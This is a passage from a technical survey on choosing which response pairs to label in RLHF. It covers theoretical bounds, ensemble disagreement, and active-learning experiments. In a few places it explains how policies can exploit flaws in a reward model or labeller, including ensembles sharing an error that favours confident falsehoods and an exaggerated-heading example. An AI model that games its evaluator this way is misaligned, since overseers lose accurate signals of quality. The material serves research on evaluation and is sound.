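
The score is the half-width minus the estimate, so the wide pair scores 2 − 4 = −2 and the near-tie scores 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Unlike uncertainty sampling, this rule stops choosing a near-tie once labels have settled it. For example, if the estimate is 0.05 and the half-width is 0.01, the score is −0.04 and the rule chooses another pair.

They calculate the saving for a case with d pairs that each depend on a different feature. The reward difference is 1 for every pair except one, where it is a small number ε. Finding the winner of that pair takes about 1/ε² labels. A rule that uses only width spreads its labels over all the pairs and needs about d/ε², while the greedy rule needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

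Zhao and Jun also give a more elaborate algorithm whose guarantee depends on how hard the particular collection is. Let λ be the share of labels that each pair receives, and let H(λ) be the matrix that results from this split. The main term in the number of labels is

ρ* = min over λ of max over pairs z of zᵀH(λ)⁻¹z / (w · z)²

The numerator is the remaining uncertainty about a pair, and the denominator is its squared reward difference. Pairs with small differences therefore need the most precise estimates. The best split assigns labels to the comparisons that provide that precision, which may include other pairs with the same features.

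A proven lower bound applies to every method that reliably ranks all the pairs. If reward differences never exceed 3, ρ* is within a factor of about 2.8 of the corresponding term in that bound. If differences can reach 10, the factor is about 2,750. The algorithm's final guarantee holds only if the choice of pairs did not depend on the labels used to fit the model, so the algorithm must collect fresh labels for all the pairs it chose.

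Ranking every pair correctly is a demanding goal, and a policy loses little if the reward model misranks two answers that differ by 0.1. Zhao and Jun do not show how their reduction in labels affects the trained policy. Some experiments have found that pairs with large quality gaps train better models than near-ties do.

### When sampling from the policy takes too long

In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) study online DPO, in which the current policy generates both responses in each pair and is then trained on the labels. They call this passive exploration because new kinds of response appear only by chance.

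One example has a single prompt and two responses, and the starting policy almost never writes the better one. Under the KL-penalised objective, the best policy multiplies the odds of the better response by exp(a/β), where a is its reward advantage and β is the penalty weight. With a = 0.2 and β = 0.01, the factor is about 485 million. The best policy can therefore nearly always give a response that the starting policy gives once in a million attempts. Until that response appears, no label can show that it is better.

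Xie and colleagues prove that, with a fixed probability that does not shrink as β does, online DPO stays at least 1/8 of a reward point below the best policy for the first

½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds

with one label per round. That is 259 rounds for β = 0.02 and about 134,000 for β = 0.01. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give these as the best values for InstructGPT. Rewards in a real system have a different scale, so the figures illustrate how steeply the cost rises and do not predict it.

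Passive sampling does much better when the penalty is strong. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that the total regret of passive sampling then grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. The penalty keeps every candidate for the best policy within a bounded ratio of the starting policy, so no important response can be extremely rare. In *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, Wang, Hong and Wang (2026) removed another term from the bound, which can be large for complex reward models. With η = 1/β and numerical rewards between 0 and 1, their bound still has a factor of η exp(2η), which is 7.4 at β = 1 and nearly 5 billion at β = 0.1. They prove similar results for preference labels. They conclude that passive sampling has the better guarantee under a strong penalty, and added exploration does under a weak one.

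Labels on the current policy's responses also have a proven advantage over labels collected once at the start. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows that each update can improve how well the policy's samples cover good responses, which makes the next batch of labels more informative. If each batch is larger than a threshold C, the error shrinks by a constant factor per round. With n labels on the starting policy's responses alone, the error shrinks only in proportion to √(C/n) in the worst case. However, C can be exponential in the distance between the starting policy and the best one. Fresh labels therefore help a great deal once good responses begin to appear, but that can still take a very long time.

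### Exploring by preference

Xie and colleagues' remedy adds a bonus to DPO that pushes the policy away from responses the starting policy would write. It compares one response from the current policy with one from the starting policy. The method removes the exponential dependence on 1/β but leaves one on R_max, the range of possible rewards.

A label provides little information when one answer almost always wins. Suppose the starting policy's usual answer has a reward of 0 and two new answers have rewards of 8 and 10. Against the usual answer, the answer worth 10 loses about 0.5 times in 10,000 and the answer worth 8 loses about 3.4 times in 10,000, so it would be hard to tell which is better even with thousands of labels. When the two new answers are compared with each other, the better one wins 88% of the time, and a few dozen labels would be enough. Li and Yan use a similar three-response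 example to prove that comparisons with a fixed starting policy can leave the trained policy short of the best policy for exponentially many rounds.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, solve this by raising the standard of comparison in stages:

1. The starting policy serves as the first opponent, and people compare its responses with those of the policy in training.
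2. Training adds a bonus for policies that might, given the labels so far, have a high chance of beating the opponent.
3. The resulting policy becomes the opponent for the next stage, and the process repeats about R_max times.

The bonus depends on the chance of winning, not on the reward itself. Once a response would almost certainly win, uncertainty about how far ahead it is adds almost nothing to the bonus. While the opponent is weak, each stage improves on it by at least a constant amount of reward. Once the opponent is good enough that new responses are at most 1 point of reward better, a small error in the chance of winning means a fairly small error in reward, and the exponential factor disappears.

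The method gets within ε of the best policy with a number of labels proportional to d R_max⁷/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. This number grows polynomially with R_max, which is eventually slower than exponential growth, but the result does not guarantee savings at moderate reward ranges. Ignoring constants, R_max⁷ is larger than exp(R_max) until R_max reaches about 21. At R_max = 10, R_max⁷ is 10 million, while exp(R_max) is about 22,000.

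Li and Yan reach polynomial growth by comparing the current policy with the previous one. Their proof covers a single prompt with a finite list of responses, and the bound grows with the square of the number of responses. For a language model, that number would be extremely large.

### Which assumptions fail for language models

| Result | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | Gap on the worst prompt shrinks as 1/√T | Linear reward, known fixed features, Bradley–Terry labels, fixed prompts |
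| Ji and colleagues | About d²/Δ² labels in total | Linear reward, known features, known formula for preferences, known minimum gap Δ |
| Zhao and Jun | Correct winner for every pair | Linear score on known features, known formula for preferences, fixed pool, no exact ties |
| Kim and colleagues | Error shrinks by a constant factor per round | Policy and reward linear in known features, Bradley–Terry labels |
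| Chen and colleagues | Labels grow as a power of R_max | True reward among the candidates, Bradley–Terry labels, preference probabilities linear in known features |

The easiest assumption to satisfy is that the features are known. Das and colleagues suggest computing them with a pretrained language model whose last layer has been removed. The assumption then holds as long as the developer trains only a new last layer. If training changes the whole network, the features change too, and past labels no longer measure the same directions. Liu and colleagues note that these methods often rely on local approximations to the reward model, and that nobody has fully studied how good the approximations are for deep networks.

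All five proofs also assume realisability, meaning that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the true preferences exactly. Freezing the features makes this assumption harder to satisfy, because a weighted sum of frozen features is unlikely to capture everything people care about in an answer.

The Bradley–Terry model also describes human labellers imperfectly. It treats all differences between labellers as chance, but real labellers can make the same mistake consistently. If most of them prefer a confident falsehood, the proofs guarantee that the reward model will learn to score it higher.

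Das and colleagues, and Zhao and Jun, select from a fixed collection, so their guarantees do not carry over to responses that appear later through policy drift. The other proofs allow the policy to change, but this makes their bounds too large to serve as estimates of a real labelling budget. The reasoning behind the rules carries over best: measuring directions that past labels missed, no longer labelling what is settled, and comparing good responses with each other.

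### Why disagreement cannot reveal a shared error

Assuming realisability also hides the errors that ensemble members can share. If every member could represent the true reward and had enough varied labels, they would all approach it and their shared errors would vanish. Without realisability, they can all converge on the same wrong reward. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) analyses what disagreement between members can measure in that case.

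Put the scores of J members on a common scale, and remove any constant amount by which a member scores all responses to a prompt too high or too low. Member j's score for a response is then

rⱼ = q + c + uⱼ

where q is the true quality, c is an error that all members share, and uⱼ is an error specific to that member. Suppose the errors average zero over the responses and are independent of each other. The ensemble's mean score is q + c + ū, where ū is the average of the specific errors. Averaging reduces the specific errors but leaves c untouched, so the variance of the mean's error is

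Var(c) + Var(u)/J

Disagreement is the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean. Subtracting the mean score from a member's score gives

rⱼ − r̄ = uⱼ − ū

Both q and c have cancelled. Expected disagreement is therefore (J − 1)/J × Var(u), which depends only on the specific errors.

If each member's error has variance 1 and any two members' errors have correlation ρ, then Var(c) = ρ and Var(u) = 1 − ρ. With five members, this gives:

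| Correlation between members' errors | Variance of the mean's error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.16 |

The error variance of an ensemble's mean and the members' disagreement around that mean always add up to 1, the error variance of a single member. If two ensembles have equally accurate members, the one that disagrees more therefore has the more accurate mean, and low disagreement can indicate heavily correlated errors. With five members and a correlation of 0.8, the mean's error variance is 0.84, of which errors specific to individual members contribute only 0.04. Even if labels chosen by disagreement removed all of those errors, about 95% of the error variance would remain. Adding members would not help much either, since the variance would still be 0.802 with 100 members.

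These are averages over many responses. Within one ensemble, the specific errors may be larger on some responses than on others, and disagreement among its members can still reveal those responses.

Optimisation can also inflate an ensemble's mean score more when its members' errors are correlated. Afrin and Shihab study best-of-n sampling, where the response with the highest mean score is chosen from n candidates. They show that, if the errors don't have unusually heavy tails, the chosen response's score overstates its quality by at most √(2v log n) on average, where v is the variance of the mean score's error. For n = 100, this limit is 1.36 when the errors are uncorrelated and 2.78 when their correlation is 0.8. Afrin and Shihab do not extend the guarantee to a policy that trains continually against the ensemble, because its responses may shift to where the errors no longer average zero.

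A more complex function of the scores would not solve the problem. In pair D, the confident falsehood in a familiar style, all five members score the false answer 2.94 points higher. That answer might really be 2.94 points better, or it might be 1 point worse, with every member overrating it by 3.94 points. The scores are identical in both cases, so any calculation that uses only the scores must give the same result.

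Afrin and Shihab's proof generalises this. If any function h of the prompt and response that averages zero is added to the true quality and subtracted from every member's error, every score stays the same, but the shared error shifts by the amount h specifies. Variance, vote entropy and mutual information are calculated from the scores, so none of them can reveal the change. Identifying a shared error requires outside evidence about quality or extra assumptions about how the errors behave.

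A human label can supply that evidence. If the false answer in pair D were 2.94 points better than the other answer, labellers would choose the other answer only 5% of the time. If it were 1 point worse, they would choose the other answer 73% of the time. Even one label favouring the other answer is therefore strong evidence of a shared error.

The outside check has errors of its own. Afrin and Shihab show that independent noise in a single check looks exactly like an error shared by all the members. If the check's noise has variance 0.5, five members with uncorrelated errors will appear to have a mean error variance of 0.70 instead of 0.20. Using two checks whose errors are independent of each other and of the members' errors solves this, because the noise cancels in the covariance between the errors measured against one check and those measured against the other. An exact test of correctness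 and a separate judge would be a better pair than two similar language models.

Human labellers' errors may not be independent of the reward model's, because the model learned from people like them. If the same confident style misleads both, the labels will agree with the scores and the check will miss the error.

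## Experiments on fixed collections of responses

The cheapest way to test a selection rule is to replay a finished labelling project. An experimenter hides the labels on a collection of response pairs and uses the rule to choose which labels to reveal. Training and selection then alternate as usual until the budget runs out. Because every rule is applied to the same pairs, any difference between the final models comes from the selection, apart from chance.

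This design can use real human labels, which would cost far too much to collect again for every rule. However, all the responses are fixed before the experiment starts, so there is no policy drift. The experiment therefore can't measure how well a rule detects new kinds of responses when they first appear, and a rule can select only comparisons that are already in the collection.

### Disagreement on human comparisons

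Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, used Stiennon and colleagues' training set of 92,858 comparisons of Reddit summaries. Gleave and Irving estimate that 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each would take one person more than four years of full-time work, so saving even a modest share of that time would matter.

Gleave and Irving used reward models with 417 million parameters. Every ensemble member started as a copy of the same pretrained language model with a new, random final layer, and was trained on its own random half of the labels. For each label, a program drew 16 pairs at random and a rule chose one of them, up to 4,096 labels. They tried uncertainty sampling, the variance of the members' predictions, and Thompson sampling, which picks one member at random and takes the candidate with the highest reward under that member.

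None of the three rules significantly beat random choice over five runs. The result was the same with 1,024 labels, and when the reward models were tested on summaries of news articles. The rules had little room to do better than random choice, though, because a model of this size trained on the full dataset agreed with the labellers on only 61.8% of test pairs, about 12 points better than guessing.

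Gleave and Irving then tested how well the ensemble's uncertainty predicted its error. They trained a model on all the human labels and used its predictions to generate artificial labels whose true probabilities they knew. They then compared the variance among ensemble members with the actual error on each pair. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. Even the best ensemble's variance therefore accounted for only about 13% of the variation in error.

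They suspect that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because the model stays close to what it learned in pretraining, but this also means that the members' predictions differ little. For uncertainty sampling, they give another explanation. Label noise varied greatly between pairs and was often large enough to mask the epistemic uncertainty. They also warn that random choice may be unusually strong on a task as narrow as summarisation, and that ensembles with thousands of members might do better.

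### Too many labels on the same prompts

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, reused the same Reddit comparisons and found a more mundane problem, repeated prompts. The roughly 92,000 comparisons cover only about 14,000 prompts, so most prompts appear several times. In each round, a rule chose 320 pairs before the model was retrained. When the rule was based on mutual information, only about 70% of the prompts in a batch were distinct, and the same prompt was sometimes chosen more than ten times.

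To spread the labels over more prompts, their method, BAL-PM, scores a pair with prompt x by

mutual information + β [log D(x) − ψ(n(x) + 1)]

D(x) is twice the distance from x to its 13th-nearest prompt in the whole collection, so unusual prompts score higher. n(x) counts the labelled prompts at least as close to x as that neighbour. ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. With the paper's setting of β = 0.01, the first labelled neighbour lowers a pair's score by 0.01, the second by 0.005 and the tenth by 0.001. The program updates n(x) after every pick, so choosing one copy of a prompt lowers the scores of the other copies even before the preference model is retrained.

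BAL-PM needed about 33% fewer labels than random choice to predict held-out Reddit labels equally well. The preference model was an ensemble of small networks on a frozen 7-billion-parameter language model. The reduction was almost the same with frozen models of 70 billion and 140 billion parameters. Choosing by mutual information alone did no better than random choice at any of these sizes. Dropping either term from BAL-PM made it worse, and so did replacing mutual information with the entropy of the average prediction, as one would expect from Gleave and Irving's account of label noise.

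The paper also reports a 68% saving, which comes from testing the same preference models on 2,284 comparisons of news summaries. The abstract presents the two figures as results on two datasets, but all the training labels came from the Reddit collection. Mutual information alone beat random choice on the news test too, so selection seems to have helped more when the test material differed from the training material.

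That is encouraging for anyone worried about policy drift, but the news test changes the documents to be summarised, whereas policy drift can change the answers while the prompts stay the same. BAL-PM's extra term depends only on prompts, so it doesn't favour a new kind of answer to a familiar question.

Redundancy probably explains less of Gleave and Irving's result. They chose each pair from 16 random candidates, which limits how often a rule can select the same prompt, whereas Melo and colleagues ranked the whole pool. Some of BAL-PM's saving may also depend on having six or seven comparisons per prompt in the collection. A developer with many new prompts would have fewer duplicates to avoid. Melo and colleagues leave open whether the resulting preference models would train better policies.

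### Moderate differences in reward

A rule can also avoid redundancy by scoring a whole batch at once. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, take this approach with a method from the statistics of experimental design. As before, let z be the difference between two responses' features and p the predicted probability that the first response wins. The information that a batch of labels provides about the feature weights is the matrix

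Σ p(1 − p) z zᵀ

summed over the pairs in the batch. Their rule, D-optimal design, looks for the batch whose matrix has the largest determinant. The determinant is large when the pairs differ in many directions, so a near-copy of a pair already in the batch adds little.

The two factors in each term conflict. z zᵀ favours pairs of responses that are far apart, while p(1 − p), the weight APO also uses, favours pairs whose outcome is hard to predict.

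Suppose responses have a single feature whose true weight is 1, so that two responses whose features differ by t also differ by t in reward. The information in one label is then t²p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the better response wins. It is 0.06 for a difference of 0.5, reaches its maximum of 0.44 at a difference of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time, and falls to 0.09 for a difference of 6. Uncertainty sampling would instead choose the smallest difference available.

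Shen and colleagues compared eight rules on prompts from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets, with responses from three language models of 2 billion to 8 billion parameters. The collection held ten responses to each of 40,000 prompts, and an existing reward model supplied the labels. In each round, they drew 500 prompts, sampled 20,000 of the possible response pairs, and used each rule to select 125 to 1,000 of them.

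D-optimal design, with or without a term for the labels already collected, gave the best and most stable results. It beat rules including uncertainty sampling, a batch version of mutual information, and choosing the pairs with the largest predicted reward gap, which is the certainty stage of Muldrew's rule. One of the two measures was the true reward of the response that each reward model ranked first out of 500. This is a more relevant test than accuracy on ordinary pairs because a poor response can rank first if the reward model overestimates it.

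Smaller batches with more frequent retraining worked better. Retraining took little compute because Shen and colleagues trained only a small network on frozen representations of the text. Comparing answers to different prompts also made every rule more efficient, and uncertainty sampling gained the most. It is less clear how well D-optimal design would work with human labellers, who contradict one another and may find it awkward to compare answers to different prompts, such as a poem and an answer about tax.

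### Nine rules and thirty models

The experiments so far evaluated each rule by the reward or preference model it produced. *ActiveUltraFeedback* tests both a reward model and a policy, and finds that the two can benefit from different data.

The researchers generated answers to about 60,000 prompts in advance, using 30 open-weight models with half a billion to 671 billion parameters. A language-model judge, Qwen3-235B, also rated each answer in advance, from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. For every prompt, a rule then chose two of the 30 answers to compare, and the one with the higher average rating won. Because every prompt was used, the experiment tests how to choose pairs of answers, not how to choose prompts.

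Five of the nine rules use an ensemble of 20 small networks on a frozen reward model. For each answer, the ensemble gives a range of plausible rewards, which is its average prediction plus or minus one or two standard deviations. Suppose the ranges for four answers are 2.5 to 3.5 for A, 2.3 to 3.3 for B, −2 to 1 for C, and −3 to 0 for D. These invented numbers show how the rules differ:

| Rule | How it chooses | Its choice here |
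|---|---|---|
| InfoMax | The pair whose chance of winning has the widest plausible range | C and D |
| Double Thompson sampling (DTS) | Draws a random reward from each range and takes the highest, then draws again until a different answer comes out on top | A and B |
| MaxMinLCB | The answer with the best worst-case chance against any rival, and the rival most likely to beat it | A and B |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) | The highest answer in one set of random draws and the lowest in another | Most often A and D |
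| DeltaUCB | The pair in which one answer's best-case chance of winning is highest | A and D |

InfoMax picks C and D because C could win anywhere from 12% to 98% of the time. InfoMax, DTS and MaxMinLCB all come from research on dueling bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and sees only which one wins. DTS and MaxMinLCB search for the best option. The researchers designed DRTS and DeltaUCB to find one good answer and one bad one.

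The other four rules make no predictions. One is random choice. The UltraFeedback rule has the judge rate four random answers and pairs the best with one of the others. MaxMin has the judge rate all 30 answers and pairs the best with the worst. DeltaQwen uses no judge. It pairs an answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and always treats the larger model's answer as the better one.

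The researchers used each rule's chosen pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with DPO and, separately, a new reward model. The table shows the policy's average gain on four benchmarks (mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general preference) and the reward model's gain on RewardBench 2. The starting scores were 0.506 for the policy and 0.290 for the reward model. The last column gives the average difference between the judge's ratings of the winning and losing answers.

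| Rule | Policy's gain | Reward model's gain | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMinLCB | 0.016 | 0.230 | 0.18 |
| DTS | 0.023 | 0.224 | 0.27 |
| InfoMax | 0.016 | 0.297 | 0.51 |
| UltraFeedback rule | 0.036 | 0.287 | 0.94 |
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 | 0.96 |
| DeltaQwen | 0.137 | 0.100 | 1.63 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 | 2.59 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.312 | 2.78 |
| MaxMin | 0.111 | 0.318 | 3.32 |

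The researchers treat differences below 0.008 for the policy and 0.02 for the reward model as noise. By that standard, InfoMax was clearly worse than random selection for training the policy and about equal to it for training the reward model. It mostly chose answers from small, older models, whose erratic quality made their rewards hard to predict.

The policy's gain follows the rating gap closely up to a gap of about 1.6 and then levels off. DTS and MaxMinLCB found excellent answers but compared them with other excellent answers. The policy did better with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB than with 60,000 pairs from random choice or any of the dueling-bandit rules. AlpacaEval 2, the general-preference benchmark, inflates this advantage, but the average gain on the other three benchmarks is 0.083 for DRTS and 0.036 for random choice.

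### How far these results carry

The advantage for the reward model is much less certain. The researchers picked the settings for each active rule from a grid of 12 combinations by their performance on the same benchmarks, while random choice had no settings to tune. When they repeated the selection with five random seeds, the reward model's average gain fell to 0.277 for DRTS and 0.282 for DeltaUCB, about the same as the 0.278 from random choice. The policy's gains held up better, at 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB.

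Results for InfoMax also varied with the prompts. The reward model did better with InfoMax than with random choice on three prompt collections, by 0.019 to 0.031, but worse by 0.054 on the largest, which had 272,000 prompts. The policy did worse with InfoMax on all four collections.

Changing the training algorithm also made a large difference. With SimPO, a relative of DPO, the policy gained 0.166 from random pairs, 0.175 from DeltaUCB's and 0.181 from DRTS's. The standard deviation between SimPO runs was 0.015, so the differences between these gains could easily be due to chance. With IPO, another relative of DPO, DRTS still beat random selection by 0.035, but DeltaUCB beat it by only 0.003. Training on InfoMax's pairs with IPO cut the policy's score on the mathematics benchmark from 0.758 to almost zero.

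A language-model judge, rather than people, supplied all the labels in these comparisons. On a set of comparisons that people had also judged, it agreed with them 62.7% of the time. A rule that works well with this judge may therefore be less useful with human labellers, especially where they disagree with the judge.

### Good training pairs and informative labels

DeltaQwen's policy gained the most, even though DeltaQwen requires no labels and just treats the larger model's answer as better. The downstream results therefore mainly measure how useful pairs are for training, and a pair can be useful for training even if the developer learns nothing new from its label. In the example with four answers, A beats D between 92% and 99.8% of the time, so a developer would learn little by asking a person which is better. Training on the pair still pushes the policy toward answers like A and away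 from answers like D.

DPO's implied rewards all start at zero, so every pair initially has the same weight in training, however much its two answers differ in quality. A pair of nearly equal answers moves the policy in a more or less arbitrary direction, while a pair in which one answer is much better almost certainly has the right label and moves the policy toward real improvement.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, isolated this effect using bold section headings. Their 3-billion-parameter model wrote 5.9 headings per response on average. Training it to imitate responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. But when they used DPO to train it on pairs in which a response with three headings was preferred to one with two, the average rose to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. Reversing the preference reduced the average to 1.1.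 When both responses in a pair had the same number of headings, the average was 6.1, close to the original.

The policy learned from the difference between the answers and extrapolated it far beyond anything in the data, which is how mediocre answers can improve a stronger model. In a larger test, Geng and colleagues matched the performance of Tülu 3, a strong open model of the time, by training on answers from a 3-billion-parameter model paired with worse answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. But the 81 headings also illustrate overoptimisation. Answers from strong and weak models differ in more than quality, perhaps in length or tone, and a policy trained on large gaps may exaggerate those differences as well.

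A reward model, by contrast, must rank several answers from the same policy during reinforcement learning, and these are often close in quality. Training it on comparisons between a 671-billion-parameter model and a tiny one doesn't help much with that. DeltaQwen's pairs produced one of the best policies but by far the worst reward model. The researchers attribute the reward model's poor performance to the lack of variety in comparing the same two models every time.

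The proof favouring near-ties applies to training a reward model, because Zhao and Jun want to identify the right winner for every pair. *ActiveUltraFeedback* does not refute it. There, DTS and MaxMinLCB produced poor reward models from close comparisons, but they compared almost only excellent answers and collected one label per prompt. Zhao and Jun's rule searches the whole collection and can request more labels for a pair whose winner is still uncertain. In their own experiments, it improved both reward-model accuracy and best-of-n sampling. For training a policy, however, the DPO results favour pairs with large gaps.

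Part of the conflict disappears once it is clear whose estimate makes a pair a near-tie. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, score each pair by

|reward gap according to an external reward model| − |reward gap implied by the policy|

A pair scores highest when the gap in quality between its two answers is large but the gap the policy assigns them is small. On existing preference datasets, with two models of 8 billion and 9 billion parameters, training on the highest-scoring pairs produced better policies than training on pairs chosen by either gap alone. *Less is More* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the two gaps, so they carry different information.

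This score requires a trustworthy estimate of the real gap, which is what a developer buys labels to get, so it is better suited to filtering pairs after labelling than to choosing which pairs people should label. It also discards some of the pairs that an overseer would most want to see, those on which the reward model and the policy strongly disagree. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the policy favoured the correct one by 5.5. The difference between these signed gaps is 11.7, which would have been among the highest scores in the dataset. Taking absolute values before subtracting reduces the score to 0.7, which is below average. Huang and colleagues chose this form to keep mislabelled pairs out of training.

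A rule can also choose pairs with large quality gaps only if the pool contains them. When *ActiveUltraFeedback* restricted DRTS to answers from the 15 largest models, the policy's gain fell from 0.112 to 0.017, less than random choice had achieved with all 30 models. With five large and five small models, the gain was 0.090. In ordinary RLHF, the candidates usually come from one policy at a time, so they may vary no more in quality than the 15 large models' answers did. *Random Is Hard to Beat* tested selection on such a pool, with a policy that kept changing, and found little or no gain over random choice.

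## Experiments in which the policy changes during training

In some experiments, the labels affect which responses are available to label later. The current policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, a selection rule picks pairs, and a simulated labeller chooses the better response in each pair. The labels update the policy, directly or through a reward model, and the new policy generates the next batch of responses. Two rules that start from the same model soon have different responses to choose from, so the experiment can show whether a rule still picks useful pairs as the policy drifts.

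Each selection rule needs its own training run, and usually several, because small chance differences early in a run can grow. Most researchers do three or fewer runs per setting. They also use a model as the labeller, since no team could pay people to answer tens of thousands of questions in each run. Often the same model grades the finished policy. The grade then measures how well the policy matches that labeller's preferences, so a policy can score higher by exploiting the labeller's flaws.

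### Early tests

In the *D2PO* experiments, which showed a frozen reward model's accuracy falling to chance level, Singhal and colleagues also compared choosing the pairs with the smallest reward gap (uncertainty sampling) with choosing pairs at random. The two methods generally performed about equally, though random choice did better on one of the five tasks. *D2PO* reduced the number of new labels needed by using the regularly updated reward model to label many more of the policy's responses, then training the policy on those machine labels too. On the word-list task, this method needed 100 new labels to reach a reward that took 300 when the policy trained on the new labels alone.

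*Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested choosing responses for coverage. The policy, Llama-2 7B, wrote four responses to each of 16,800 prompts. A GPT model graded some of the responses, and a weaker model trained on those grades labelled the rest. With 1,200 grades, choosing responses by the k-centre procedure raised accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, by 1.02 points, compared with 0.62 for random choice. But results varied between runs by 0.6 to 0.8 points, and on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 random choice produced a larger gain than k-centre, 1.42 points compared with 0.99.

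That experiment provides little evidence about drift because the policy changed only once. It does show one benefit of labelling the policy's own responses, which is that the grader trains on more bad answers. The alternative was a set of human-written answers, and nearly all of them were good.

### Google DeepMind's tenfold saving

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, report a much larger saving. At Google DeepMind, they trained Gemma 9B, a 9-billion-parameter language model, using up to 200,000 prompts and one label per prompt. Their simulated labeller was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scored both responses, used the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the difference in scores into a probability that one would be preferred, and drew the label at random with that probability, so the labels were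 noisy, as human labels are.

They compared four ways of training:

| Method | Which policy wrote the labelled responses | How they chose the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy | Two random samples |
| Periodic | A policy retrained after every 25,600 labels | Two random samples |
| Online | The current policy, updated after every 64 labels | Two at random from 16 samples |
| Information-directed | The current policy, updated after every 64 labels | The pair among 16 samples with the most disagreement |

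The labeller then compared each trained policy's responses with the starting policy's on 1,000 new prompts. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the information-directed method reached a win rate that the offline method needed more than 200,000 labels to match.

The measure of disagreement comes from an epistemic neural network. An ordinary reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one reward. An epistemic neural network also takes an index, here from 0 to 100, that determines which version of the model computes the reward. Version 0 is the ordinary reward model, which trains the policy. Versions 1 to 100 are the ensemble. They all share the large network that processes the text and differ only in small networks on top of it, which add well under 5% to the parameter count.

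Each of the 100 versions adds together the outputs of its own two small networks. One keeps its random starting weights throughout training, and the other learns from the labels. Where there are enough labels, the trained network learns to correct for the random one and the versions come to agree, but the random outputs still make them differ where labels are few. This addresses the problem that Gleave and Irving suspected in their own ensembles, that the members were too similar.

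Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs. For each pair, each of the 100 versions predicts the probability that the first response wins. The labeller receives the pair whose predictions have the highest variance, the same score that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017.

In an example from Asghari and colleagues, the prompt asked whether a remark about the water in food was positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and comparing them would have wasted a label. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral." The example comes from the network before it was trained on any labels, so the disagreement came entirely from random weights. At that stage, the rule mostly picks responses that the shared network represents differently. Later labels determine which of those differences no longer need testing.

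In a second example, a reading-comprehension question, both responses in the highest-variance pair gave the same answer but supported it differently, so a preference label on that pair cannot show whether the answer is correct.

### How much of the saving comes from selection

The tenfold figure compares the information-directed method with the offline one, and the two differ in much more than how they choose responses to label. The information-directed method also labels fresh responses and updates both models after every 64 labels. It trains the policy partly on the best and worst of 16 responses, as scored by the reward model, while the offline method trains on random pairs. It uses a modified training signal that keeps performance from collapsing.

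Comparing the online and information-directed methods isolates selection much better. Both draw 16 responses from the current policy, but the online method sends the labeller a random pair and the information-directed method sends the pair with the highest variance. The top layers of their reward models also differ, but Asghari and colleagues found that the larger layers did not help the other methods. They conclude that online training and selection each bring large gains. However, they show the gap between these two methods only on a plot and do not say how many labels selection saved, so the tenfold figure should not be quoted as the effect of selection.

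The periodic method's first update comes after 25,600 labels. When the information-directed method had used 20,000 labels, the periodic method, like the offline one, had labels only on the starting policy's responses. The comparison therefore doesn't show how often a developer needs to collect fresh labels, or whether two or three early updates would have produced much of the gain.

Asghari and colleagues also project a 1,000-fold saving, with one million labels doing the work of one billion. This is an extrapolation. They fitted each method's win rate after n labels with

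w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. Under this formula, the saving grows as a power of n. For it to rise from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed method as for the offline one. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold. The offline runs stopped at 200,000 labels, so the projection extends their curve 5,000 times beyond the data.

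The labeller is separate from the 9-billion-parameter reward model, so its grades would expose a policy that exploited the reward model's errors, but not one that exploited the labeller's own.

### Sending only some prompts to the labeller

In the DeepMind experiment, every prompt went to the labeller. AERO, the method of Singhal, Huang and Fayek, also chooses which prompts to send. In each batch of 128 prompts, it sends those with high vote entropy to the labeller, and the ensemble labels the rest. This is called routing.

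The dividing line comes from a method that Nobuyuki Otsu published in 1979 for separating light from dark areas in images. It sorts the batch's scores and splits them into two groups so as to maximise

w₀ w₁ (u₀ − u₁)²

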